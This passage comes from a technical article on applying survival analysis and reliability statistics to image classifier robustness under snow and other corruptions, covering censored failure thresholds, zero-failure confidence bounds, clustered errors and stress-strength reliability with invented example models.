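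If the tester added a level 6 and no photograph failed there, the distance would be one level and N would be the ten failures at level 5. Then α would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the test would indicate sufficient follow-up after only one extra level, which is too easy a standard. The plain Weibull predicts about nine new failures at level 6, so seeing none would be good evidence against that curve, but the survivors could still fail at level 8. The formula is also meant for exact failure times, which a grid doesn't supply. Even with exact times, *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) found in simulations that the test indicates sufficient follow-up too often when it isn't sufficient.

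RECeUS, a newer method that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe, is more demanding. The tester fits curves with and without a never-fail group and continues only if a curve with such a group has the lowest AIC. The estimated never-fail fraction must exceed 0.025, and at the end of the study, τ, the ratio S₀(τ)/S(τ) must be below 0.05. A small ratio means that few of the survivors can still fail.

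Model A does not pass the AIC comparison. If a tester ignored that and assumed p = 0.3, the ratio at level 5 would be 0.41, about eight times the limit. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) notes that RECeUS doesn't calculate how long a study should have been, but a tester can calculate this from the fitted curve. The ratio falls below 0.05 a little past level 8 if p = 0.3, and just before level 11 if p = 0.2. The snow may hide the objects before that level, and then no test could provide the missing evidence.

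Cure models have given unreliable answers when researchers used them too early in follow-up. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite an analysis of six cancer trials, each at two follow-up times. The early estimates of mean survival sometimes differed considerably from the later ones, in unpredictable directions. Anyone who fits a never-fail group to image classifier tests that cover only a short range of shift should expect similar errors.

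A less strict definition of p may be enough in practice. In studies of mortality, no patient is immune to death, so Mudunkotuwa and colleagues interpret the cured group as patients whose risk has become negligible. The equivalent for images would be photographs that the classifier gets right at every severity where people can still recognise the object. A tester who can produce that whole range can count these photographs directly and doesn't need the mixture model.

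### Model C has no best curve

The invented model C has 100 survivors and no failures, so its likelihood is S(5)¹⁰⁰. This is largest when S(5) = 1, but no Weibull curve reaches 1 at level 5. If β is the same as for model A, the likelihood is 0.02 with η = 50, 0.86 with η = 500 and 0.994 with η = 5,000. It keeps rising as η grows, so η has no finite best estimate. The lognormal curve has the same problem, and a mixture with p = 1 fits perfectly whatever S₀ is.

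Martín gives the exact conditions for a unique best estimate to exist in a simple test of physical devices at two stress levels. One of these conditions is at least one failure at each level. Software may still print a value of η for data like C's, but that value mostly depends on when the program stopped searching.

The tests give only a lower bound for C. On these 100 photographs, its model threshold is above level 5 for any accuracy requirement, but it could be at level 6 or level 60. To estimate the threshold, the tester has to apply heavier snow until failures appear, or use harder photographs.

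### The driving clips that never changed

A study of a driving model provides real examples of cases that never failed in testing. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, which plans a vehicle's path from camera images and writes a short explanation of its decision. They altered each of 1,996 real driving clips in eight ways: four strengths of noise, two of fog, one darkening and one brightening. They then checked whether the explanation differed from the one for the unaltered clip.

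The explanation changed in 34% of the 15,968 tests. It changed under none of the eight alterations for 26.5% of the clips, and under all eight for 2.5%. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that fragility is a property of the clip, and chance alone would not produce these figures. If every clip had the same 34% chance of a change in each test, independently of the others, only about 4% of clips (0.66⁸) would show no change in any test.

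Clips can differ in fragility without any being immune. Suppose each clip has its own chance of a change, and these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With a mean of 34% and the study's reported correlation of 0.35 between results for the same clip, about 26% of clips would never change in eight tests and about 5% would always change. The 26% is very close to the real figure, even though no clip in this calculation has a chance of exactly zero. The 5% is too high, so the calculation is only a rough description, but it shows that the study's figures don't require a group of clips that can never fail.

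The limited range of the test is another reason for caution. Only noise and fog had more than one strength, and fog had just two. Darkening had only one level, so a clip whose result never changed might have changed in a darker image. One way to test for a never-fail group would be to add stronger alterations and check whether the 26.5% keeps shrinking.

A changed explanation is not necessarily an error. In 71% of the changes, the explanation still described the same type of action. But the planned path moved more when the explanation changed, by an average of 21.8 metres compared with 4.1 metres when it didn't. A clip with an unchanged explanation may still have had a bad plan from the start.

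Priyadershi and Frtunikj also defined a safe threshold for noise, as the highest level at which the planned path's average distance from the correct path stayed within 15% of its value without noise. For all clips together, the threshold was 50 on a scale that ended at 70. Four of the six driving situations with enough clips were still within the limit at 70, so their thresholds are right-censored. The evidence is weak for two of these, stop signals and intersections, because the threshold stayed at 70 in only 56% and 58% of draws when the researchers redrew the clips at random.

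Failures can be more severe in a situation with a higher noise threshold. When the explanation changed at a stop signal, the path also shifted by a very large amount in 11.8% of cases, compared with 2.9% during lane keeping, which had a lower noise threshold. Extrapolating the thresholds beyond 70 would not reveal this difference, because a threshold measures only where failures begin.

### Whether stress tests can replace ordinary use

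Manufacturers routinely extrapolate from stress tests. In an *accelerated test*, engineers run a product at a higher temperature, voltage or pressure than in normal use, so that it fails within weeks instead of years. They then calculate how long it would last under normal conditions. If this worked for classifiers, a tester could run model C on images with much heavier snow until it failed, then use the results to estimate its very low failure rate in light snow.

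Hong and colleagues think accelerated testing can be adapted to AI. Software doesn't age or respond to voltage, but a tester can run it more often or give it more difficult inputs. They suggest identical twins for a face recognition system, as well as noisy images, deliberate attacks and scenes unlike the training data. They acknowledge that someone still has to model the acceleration factor, which links results under stress to results in normal use.

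Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that accelerated testing can't provide strong evidence that a vision model is safe. It works only when engineers understand precisely why a product fails, and a neural network probably has many interacting causes of failure. Testing can't easily reveal them all, because the test images have gaps. Testing a model only on well-lit animals may reveal some weak points, but not how the model performs in the dark.

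Hong and colleagues also say that the link to normal use is missing, which narrows the disagreement. For physical products, a known law often provides this link. Jaenada and colleagues list the Arrhenius model for heat and the inverse power law for mechanical stress, which specify how lifetime changes with the stress. There is no such law for snow on photographs. The driving study also suggests that the causes of failure differ between nuisances. Fog did the most damage at stop signals and when passing other vehicles, while heavy noise did the most when the vehicle had to edge to the right, although only seven clips showed that manoeuvre.

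Goldman and Tsotsos have the stronger case against predictions that go from one nuisance to another or past the end of the scale. Their objection is weaker within the tested range, because if a camera will encounter snow only between levels 0 and 5, the tester can measure accuracy at those levels directly, without a theory of why the model fails. Their wider complaint, that the photographs are not a random sample of what the camera will see, applies within the tested range too.

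A *step-stress test* looks even more like a severity test. Engineers raise the stress on the same devices in steps and count the failures between inspections, which produces the same type of record as the table for model A. But the standard analysis assumes *cumulative exposure*, meaning that each device carries the wear from earlier steps into later ones. In the simplest version, which Martín uses, a device fails at rate λ₁ until time τ₁ and at a higher rate λ₂ afterwards. The probability that it is still working at a later time t is

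exp(−[λ₁τ₁ + λ₂(t − τ₁)]).

The term λ₁τ₁ is the exposure from the first step, and it stays in the formula however long the second step lasts.

A fixed classifier doesn't accumulate wear. Its weights don't change during testing, so its answer at level 5 doesn't depend on whether it was already tested on the same photograph at level 4. The Weibull curve fitted to model A therefore describes how the amount of snow needed to make the classifier fail varies across photographs. A tester who enters the record into step-stress software will get estimates of a wear process that doesn't exist. The lack of wear also makes image tests more flexible than tests of physical products, because the tester can run the levels in any order, skip some, or return later with heavier snow and the same photographs.

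## Confidence bounds, including when no failure was seen

The survival curves for the invented models A, B and C describe one set of 100 photographs, but a buyer wants to know how the models would perform on photographs of this kind in general. Confidence bounds use the test results to draw conclusions about that wider population. C needs extra care because it had no failures, and several standard formulas give zero uncertainty in that case.

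### No failures in 100 photographs

Let p be the share of all such photographs on which a model would fail by level 5. The probability that it makes no errors on n independently chosen photographs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

C's limit, with n = 100, is 2.95%, so its survival curve at level 5 is at least 0.97 with 95% confidence. A tester who follows this rule will set the limit below the true p in at most 5% of tests. If C had classified only ten photographs, all correctly, the limit would have been 25.9%.

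Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer, 3% for C, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of 3" when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975.

A test with no failures is weak evidence against rare failures. A model that fails on 1% of photographs would pass a test of 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small drug trials and warn against calling a treatment harmless because no one in the trial was harmed. They also use the formula to plan a trial. The cancer drug cisplatin causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none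 loses hearing, the rate with that treatment is below 31% with 90% confidence.

Someone testing an image classifier can plan in the same way. The next table gives the number of photographs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a chosen limit.

| Limit on the failing share | Photographs needed with no failures | Photographs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
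| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The four limits match the failure rates per use that Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, lists for IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, when a system operates only occasionally. Lohn tested five image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ten kinds of damage at ten levels each. Even a perfect score at one level would have given an upper limit of 0.30%, which is too high for the two strictest rates. (A rate per use also depends on how often the camera meets each severity.)

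If the test does produce failures, the limit comes from the beta distribution. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) gives the formula, which for S failures among n photographs is

upper limit = the 95% quantile of Beta(S + 1, n − S).

With S = 0, this reduces to 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 100, the limit is 2.95% with no failures, 4.66% with one, and 6.16% with two, which is how many B had at level 1.

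### Putting bounds on a model threshold

A model's failure threshold depends on whether its accuracy meets the requirement at each level of shift, so the tester can calculate a confidence interval for the accuracy at each level and compare it with the requirement. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, 95% interval excludes an accuracy if a model with that accuracy would score at least as high as the observed score less than 2.5% of the time, or at least as low less than 2.5% of the time.

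| Severity level | A: accuracy | A: exact 95% interval | B: accuracy | B: exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.824 to 0.951 | 0.98 | 0.930 to 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.708 to 0.873 | 0.95 | 0.887 to 0.984 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.548 to 0.743 | 0.85 | 0.765 to 0.914 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.398 to 0.602 | 0.65 | 0.548 to 0.743 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.303 to 0.503 | 0.30 | 0.212 to 0.400 |

*Invented data: 100 photographs per model. C's interval is 0.964 to 1.000 at every level.*

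A clearly meets a 75% requirement at level 1, where the whole interval is above 0.75, and clearly falls short from level 3 upwards. Level 2 is inconclusive, so A's threshold is level 2 or level 3. B clearly meets the requirement up to level 3 and clearly falls short at level 4, so its threshold is level 4. C's threshold is above level 5.

Two more errors at level 3 would have left it unclear whether B's threshold was level 3 or level 4. To determine whether A fails at level 2, the tester would need roughly 300 photographs, assuming A's accuracy stayed at 80%.

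If the interval at each of the five levels has a 5% risk of missing the true accuracy, the risk that at least one of them does could be as high as 25%. The simplest correction, known as the union bound or Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the levels, which means using 99% intervals. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) applies a union bound to a classifier's classes for the same reason. With 99% intervals, A's threshold could be from level 2 to level 4 and B's from level 3 to level 5, while C's is still above level 5.

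That correction is necessary if the tester wants all five intervals to be right at once. It is too strict for the threshold alone, provided that the tester works through the levels in order:

- Work up from level 1 until a level does not clearly meet the requirement. That level is the lowest possible threshold.
- Work down from level 5 for as long as each level clearly falls short. The last such level is the highest possible threshold. If level 5 doesn't clearly fall short, there is no upper limit.

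Suppose the true threshold is level 4. The first step can exclude it only if level 4 clearly seems to meet the requirement, and the second only if level 3 clearly seems to fall short. Each of these errors has a probability of at most 2.5%, so the total risk of excluding the true threshold is at most 5%, however many levels the test has. This procedure gives the narrower results above: level 2 or 3 for A, level 4 for B, and above level 5 for C.

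### Greenwood's variance and bands for the whole curve

Exact intervals need a simple count of successes, which isn't available when photographs leave the test early. For the Kaplan-Meier estimator, statisticians use Greenwood's formula:

variance of S(s) = S(s)² × Σ d_j / [n_j (n_j − d_j)],

where d_j and n_j are again the numbers failing and at risk at level j, and the sum covers all levels up to s. For model A with complete data, the variance at level 5 is 0.16 × 0.015 = 0.0024. The standard error is its square root, 0.049, and the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side is 0.30 to 0.50.

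In the earlier invented example where 26 of the 100 photographs left early, the estimate at level 5 is also 0.40, but its standard error is 0.057, about what a complete record of 74 photographs would give. Greenwood's formula accounts only for chance variation, so the interval would be misleading if a filter had removed the hardest photographs.

A simultaneous band contains the true curve at every tested level with 95% confidence, which an interval at one level doesn't guarantee. The union bound gives a simple band that uses 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.96, widening A's range at level 5 to 0.27 to 0.53. This band is somewhat wider than necessary because the same photographs appear at every level, so the errors at different levels tend to be positively correlated.

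For C, every d_j is zero, so Greenwood's variance is zero and the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00.

### Why the bootstrap fails for C

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data. The tester draws 100 photographs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results estimates how much the result would vary across new test sets. For C, every redrawn set consists of photographs that C classified correctly, so its accuracy is 100% each time and the interval has zero width, however many sets are drawn.

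In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examine this problem in tests of language models. The CLT is the central limit theorem, the basis of the usual formula of 1.96 standard errors. They simulated 80,000 data sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. Intervals from both the usual formula and the bootstrap contained it too rarely. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

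That is an average over models of all accuracies from 0 to 1, and the shortfall is far larger for very accurate models. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 photographs will have no failures. The bootstrap interval misses the true rate in all of those tests, so it contains the true rate at most 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, another formula for proportions, because exact intervals are usually wider than they need to be. For C the choice hardly matters. The two-sided 95% interval for the failing share ends at 3.70% with Wilson's formula and 3.62% with the exact one. (Both exceed 2.95% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for errors in each direction.)

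A bootstrap interval for a threshold can also have zero width without being wrong, and Hao and Floresca's interval of 4 to 4 may be an example. When accuracy drops steeply between two levels, accuracy on nearly every resampled set may fall below the requirement at the same level.

### Bayesian bounds under two priors

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing the tester's beliefs about the failing share before the test, and updates it with the test results. The result is a direct statement of probability, such as "there is a 95% probability that the failing share is below 3%".

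The uniform prior treats every failing share from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 100 successes it becomes Beta(1, 101), with a 95% limit of 2.92%, almost the same as the exact limit. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice for someone with little prior knowledge. After the same 100 successes it becomes Beta(0.5, 100.5), with a 95% limit of 1.90%.

The difference comes entirely from the priors. The uniform prior gives a 2% chance that the failing share is below 2%, while the Jeffreys prior gives a 9% chance, and a test without failures does little to correct either. The Jeffreys limit is also more likely to be wrong. A model that fails on 2% of photographs would pass all 100 with probability 0.13, and the tester would then report a limit of 1.90%, which is below the true share.

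Both priors assign zero probability to a failing share of exactly zero. If a tester instead assigns a 50% probability to C never failing up to level 5, and spreads the other 50% uniformly over all possible failing shares, 100 successes raise the probability that C never fails to 99%. Most people would find this too strong a conclusion from 100 photographs. A buyer who receives a Bayesian bound for a model with no observed failures should ask for the prior and the exact bound.

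### Photographs that fail together

All the limits so far assume independent photographs. Images that share a class, a source photograph or a generator seed tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent images. Testing C on 100 photographs at five levels gives 500 correct answers, but using n = 500 would lower C's limit to 0.6% without any new photographs. In CNS-Bench, each slider supplied on average about 23 of the pictures at each severity, and a flaw in one slider can affect all of its pictures.

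Suppose the 100 photographs in the invented test consist of five from each of 20 classes, and A's 20 failures by level 2 are distributed as follows.

| Failures in the class | Number of classes | Total failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |

*Invented data: model A's failures by level 2, grouped by class.*

The ordinary bootstrap redraws single photographs and gives a standard error of 0.040. In a cluster bootstrap, the tester draws 20 whole classes with repeats allowed, keeps all five photographs from each, and recalculates the accuracy. This gives a standard error of 0.072, about the same as 31 independent photographs would give. The approximate 95% interval for A's accuracy widens from 0.72–0.88 to 0.66–0.94. If failures cluster to the same degree at level 3, the interval at that level is about 0.48–0.82, and A no longer clearly falls short of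 75%.

Bowyer and colleagues test a formula for clustered standard errors that gives the same 0.072 here. In their simulations, intervals based on this formula were still unreliable for small data sets, so the figures for 20 classes are rough.

The right cluster to redraw depends on what the buyer wants to know. Redrawing classes is appropriate if the 20 classes stand for many others, but if the camera will see only these 20, it adds uncertainty that the buyer doesn't face.

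Resampling by cluster doesn't help with C either, because C had no failures in any class. For the same reason, the results don't show how strongly its failures would cluster. A cautious tester can count each class as one observation. With no failures in 20 randomly chosen classes, the 95% upper limit on the share of such five-photograph groups containing a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. The share of single photographs that fail can't be higher than the share of groups containing a failure, so 13.9% is a valid limit for single photographs too, however closely the photographs in a class are related.

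### Random noise and medical images

Two studies from 2026 measure robustness by adding random changes to the same images many times. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, define a limit θ on a network's error under noise of strength σ. It is the smallest value for which

P(error with noise ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, θ is the error that 95% of noise draws do not exceed. For classifiers, the error is a Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer, with 1 being the worst score.

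Levene and Harris tried this on five data sets, of which only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, consists of images. The network classified 97.9% of 1,000 digits without noise correctly, with a Brier score of 0.0137. They raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, changed a random share of the pixels, and fitted a smooth curve to the results.

| Share of pixels changed | σ at which θ reaches twice the original error |
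|---|---|
| 25% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 75% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.15 |

*Results for MNIST from Levene and Harris.*

These figures are useful as model thresholds for noise, with two reservations. The limit θ covers the randomness of the noise but not the choice of digits, so it isn't a confidence bound for new images. Twice the original error is also a stricter standard for a better network. On a heart disease data set, the Brier score started at 0.106, almost four times the level that counts as failure on MNIST, but never doubled. The results table lists σ = 1, the end of the scale, for that data set. This threshold is right-censored, but that is clear only from the next column, where the error is still below twice the original.

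θ is also an estimate, because it comes from a limited number of noise draws. By the zero-failure formula, the chance that 59 independent draws all fall below the true 95% quantile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the largest error in 59 draws is an upper limit for θ with 95% confidence.

The other study follows the procedure of an earlier benchmark. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure *probabilistic robustness*, the probability that a model's answer stays correct when an image is changed randomly within a set limit. They make 100 random versions of every test image and count only images that the model classifies correctly when unchanged. They also report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly in at least 90%, 95% or 99% of versions. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on small photographs, these shares were 95.0%, 93.5% and 89.8%.

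One hundred versions are too few to check the 99% mark for a single image. An image with a true failure rate of 3% has a 19% chance of passing by producing at most one error in 100 versions. The average over thousands of images is much more reliable.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the procedure to PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, 7,180 of them for testing. It compares ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 under six kinds of image damage.

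| Damage | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| Defocus | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Brightness increased | 62.8 | 67.9 |
| Brightness reduced | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Colour saturation | 77.0 | 76.9 |

*Selected results: probabilistic robustness on PathMNIST, in percent.*

ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the undamaged images correctly but would classify only about 36% of all the images correctly under motion blur, so motion blur is a serious weakness. The scores leave out images that the model already got wrong. The 36% counts those images as wrong, although the model might classify some of them correctly once they are blurred.

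The study reports no confidence intervals, but its figures are enough for a rough estimate. If the researchers used the whole test set, ResNet-18's scores come from about 6,500 images and 650,000 answers. The margin on the saturation score would be about 0.1 percentage points if all the answers were independent, and up to 1.0 if each image counted as one observation. The 0.14-point gap between the two models under saturation is therefore too small to interpret, but the 6.3-point gap under defocus is well beyond chance. The true margins could be wider still, because pathology images are often small pieces of larger slides and several may come from one patient.

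Any such score also depends on how the tester generates the random changes, and a confidence interval does not correct for differences between those changes and the ones that occur in use. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) argues that a distribution chosen in advance may be inappropriate and learns one from the data instead, which gives a more conservative score.

### Survivors by luck

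Large benchmarks test many models under many nuisances, and some models will finish without a failure by chance. A model that fails on 3% of photographs has a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, of classifying 100 photographs without a failure. If a tester tries 40 models with this failure rate, about two will probably show no failures, even though they are no better than the rest. With 14 nuisances for each model, as in CNS-Bench, there are 560 combinations, and about 27 of them would show no failures.

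The union bound allows for this. If the tester picks out a clean record after testing k models or combinations, the upper limit becomes

1 − (0.05/k)^(1/n).

For 100 photographs, this is 4.0% with k = 3, 6.5% with k = 40 and 8.9% with k = 560. A buyer who noticed C only because it did best of the three invented models should use 4.0% instead of 2.95%. k has to include every model and nuisance in the search, even those missing from the final report, so someone who sees only the published results can't make the correction.

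A second test is often better than a correction. If the tester runs only the chosen model on 100 fresh photographs and it again makes no errors, the limit from the new test is 2.95%, however many models the first round included. A model that fails on 3% of photographs would pass both rounds only about once in 440 attempts. The fresh photographs must be independent of the first set, so adding new snow to the same 100 photographs would not be enough.

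## The probability of failure in the conditions a model will meet

How often a model will fail depends on both the severity at which it fails and the weather where it is used. A classifier that fails in heavy snow may work almost perfectly in a city where heavy snow is rare. Engineers use the *stress-strength model* to combine the two.

### Stress and strength

*The Stress-Strength Model And Its Generalizations* names Birnbaum (1956) as perhaps one of the first to study the model. His example was a mass-produced component whose strength, the stress at which it breaks, varies slightly from copy to copy. The greatest stress a copy meets in the finished machine also varies, and the copy fails if that stress exceeds its strength. Kavya and Manoharan (2023), in *Estimation of Stress-Strength Reliability Based on KME Model*, trace the name "stress-strength" to a later paper by Church and Harris.

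Stress doesn't have to be a physical force. In ReliaWiki's *Stress-Strength Parameter Uncertainty Example*, the stress on a car part is the distance its owner drives, and its strength is the distance at which it breaks down. For an image classifier, the strength is an image's failure point T, and the stress is the severity Y at which the camera takes the picture. The *stress-strength reliability* is

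R = P(T > Y).

The inequality is strict because an image with a failure point of 3 already fails at level 3. To calculate R, the tester needs an *operating distribution*, which gives the share p(y) of pictures taken at each severity y. At severity y, the model is right if T > y. If T and Y are independent, the probability of this is the survival curve S(y), so

R = Σ p(y) S(y).

Independence means that, apart from the snow itself, photographs taken in heavy snow are no harder than the others. Suppose half of the 100 invented photographs show distant objects, and model A does equally well on both halves up to level 2. From level 3 it does worse on the distant objects, and still classifies 25, 15 and 10 of those 50 correctly at levels 3, 4 and 5. If snow this heavy falls only on mountain roads, where every object is distant, the correct values of S at these levels are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 instead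 of 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40. Without independence, the tester needs a separate survival curve for the photographs that occur at each severity.

### The invented models in use

In this invented operating distribution, half of the pictures have no snow and 1% have more snow than the test included.

| Severity in use | Share of pictures p(y) | A: p(y)S(y) | B: p(y)S(y) | C: p(y)S(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
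| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.5000 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.1960 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.120 | 0.1425 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.052 | 0.0680 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.0260 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.0060 | 0.02 |
| Beyond 5 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.004 | 0 to 0.0030 | 0 to 0.01 |
| R | 1.00 | 0.880 to 0.884 | 0.9385 to 0.9415 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

*Invented data: stress-strength reliability of models A, B and C.*

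The results are ranges because nobody knows how many survivors would fail beyond level 5. The last row of snow would add nothing if they all failed and 0.01 × S(5) if none did, so the width of the range is the weight beyond the test multiplied by the surviving share. C has the widest range because it has the most survivors.

A fails on about 12% of pictures in use, and B on about 6%. Nearly two-thirds of A's failures occur at levels 1 to 3, because heavier snow is rare. A developer who wants to reduce A's errors in use should therefore start with light and moderate snow. With the mountain-road photographs described above, A's R would be 0.856 to 0.858.

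The calculation treats severity in use as a whole number. If the 20% listed at level 1 covers all snow up to level 1, and the other rows work the same way, the ranges become much wider, because each failure point could lie anywhere between two tested levels. R could then be from 0.880 to 0.939 for A and from 0.939 to 0.973 for B. The gaps between levels widen these ranges far more than the 1% of pictures beyond the test does, so extra levels between 0 and 3 would be more useful than a level 6.

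The test used only photographs that the models classified correctly without snow. A buyer whose camera will also take other photographs has to multiply R by the model's accuracy at level 0, which counts any photograph the model gets wrong at that level as a failure at every level. With an accuracy of 95%, B's R would fall from 0.9385 to 0.892.

### When a harsher climate changes the ranking

B's survival curve is higher than A's at levels 1 to 4 and lower at level 5. The next table compares the operating distribution above with two harsher ones.

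| Operating distribution | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.880 to 0.884 | 0.9385 to 0.9415 |
| Steady snow: 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 at levels 0 to 5 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
| Clear or blizzard: 0.70 at level 0 and 0.30 at level 5 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

*Invented data: R under three operating distributions.*

Harsher weather alone doesn't put A ahead. With no weight beyond level 5, A has the higher R only if

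0.10 p(5) > 0.08 p(1) + 0.15 p(2) + 0.20 p(3) + 0.15 p(4),

so it needs a place where blizzards are common and moderate snow is not. A's lead there also comes from only ten photographs at level 5, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* defines corruption robustness as a model's expected accuracy over a distribution of corruptions, which is close to the definition of R. The standard ImageNet-C calculation gives all five levels equal weight and level 0 no weight. The invented models A and B would then score 0.65 and 0.746, much lower than their reliability in a mostly clear climate.

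### Sampling error and requirements

A photograph's score is the share of the operating distribution that lies below its failure point. A photograph that first fails at level 3 scores 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.85, and a survivor scores at least 0.99. R is the average of these scores, so its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √100, which is 0.0155 for A and 0.0087 for B. The approximate 95% intervals for R, allowing for sampling error and the unknown results beyond level 5, are 0.850 to 0.915 for A and 0.921 to 0.959 for B.

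The same photographs appear at every level, so the levels are not independent. Calculating a standard error at each level and combining them as if the levels were independent gives 0.0096 for A, which is much too small.

For C, the standard error is again zero, so the tester has to use the exact 95% upper limit on the share of photographs that fail by level 5, which is 2.95%. In the worst case, that 2.95% all fail at level 1 and every photograph fails beyond level 5, so R is at least 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.9705, or 0.975.

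The operating distribution has sampling error too. If its weights came from a log of 100 pictures, A's standard error would rise from 0.0155 to about 0.023. *A Distribution-Free Upper Confidence Bound for Pr{Y < X}* (Birnbaum and McCarty, 1958) gives a procedure for finding how many observations of stress and strength are needed for a one-sided bound when the shapes of both distributions are unknown.

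To test a model against a requirement, the tester starts from the assumption that R is too low and rejects it only if the lower 95% confidence limit is above the requirement. With a requirement of 0.90, the results are:

- B passes, with a lower limit of 0.924.
- C passes, with a lower limit of 0.975.
- A doesn't pass, since its lower limit is 0.854. But its upper limit is 0.910, so the test hasn't shown that A falls short either.

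No test that ends at level 5 could show that R is above 0.99 under this operating distribution, however many photographs it used, because the model might fail on every picture in the remaining 1%. The buyer would have to test heavier snow or stop using the camera when snow exceeds level 5.

A simpler test picks one severity at random from the operating distribution for each photograph, runs the model once, and counts the errors. The exact binomial formulas then apply directly, but the test needs more photographs. For A, about 440 photographs tested once each would give the same precision as 100 tested at every level. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues for statistical tests of this general kind because a single run takes little time even on a network with millions of parameters. Collecting and labelling photographs often costs more than running the model, which favours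 testing each one at every level.

### When the model recovers at higher levels

If a model can fail at one level and recover at the next, R based on first failures is too low. A camera takes each picture at one severity. If the model is right at level 4, it doesn't matter to the user that it would have been wrong about the same scene at level 3. The tester should then replace S(y) with the accuracy at y:

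probability of a correct answer = Σ p(y) × accuracy at y.

In the earlier invented record of the fox, jeep, harp and canoe, with the original operating distribution, first failures give a range of 0.8175 to 0.82, while accuracy gives 0.89 to 0.90. The accuracy range is as wide as the whole weight beyond level 5 because a photograph that has already failed could recover beyond that level.

First failures are still the right basis for some uses. Suppose a camera watches one road sign while a storm builds up, and a single error is enough to cause harm. The stress is then the storm's greatest severity, as in Birnbaum's example of the component, and the model has to be right at every severity up to that one.

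### Fitting curves to stress and strength

Engineers often assume a formula for each distribution and calculate R from the fitted formulas. For exponential distributions, the result is very simple:

R = mean strength / (mean strength + mean stress).

A mean failure point of 5 and a mean severity of 1 would give 5/6, or 0.83. Shiha (2026), in *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data*, derives a longer formula for a new family of distributions, which contains an equivalent result as a special case. For two normal distributions,

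R = Φ((μ_T − μ_Y) / √(σ_T² + σ_Y²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. Reiser and Guttman, in *Statistical Inference for Reliability from Stress Strength Relationships*, derive two approximate confidence intervals for this case and use simulations to check how often they contain the true value.

This approach still works when there are survivors, because the tester can fit the strength curve with the likelihood for censored data. The Weibull and lognormal curves fitted earlier to model A give R = 0.881 and 0.880 if all the pictures beyond level 5 are at level 7. The choice of curve hardly matters here because so few pictures are that severe. If 30% of pictures were at level 10, those pictures alone would make the two values of R differ by nearly 0.03. Sometimes the severity log is censored as well, for example when a snow gauge can't register anything above level 5. Efron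 studied how to compare two samples that are both censored.

ReliaSoft's *Life Data Analysis Reference* calculates the confidence interval from how small changes in the fitted parameters would change R. This works for A and B but not for C, whose Weibull curve has no best fit. The calculation also assumes that the chosen formulas are correct. Neal, Matthews and Vangel studied how incorrect formulas affect claims of very high reliability for aircraft components. Such claims depend on the strongest stresses and the weakest parts, where there are few data to check the formulas.

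### Where the operating distribution comes from

No published study seems to have applied the stress-strength model to an image classifier under that name. But reliability researchers have used much the same sum with an *operational profile*, a software engineering term for a description of how often each input occurs in use.

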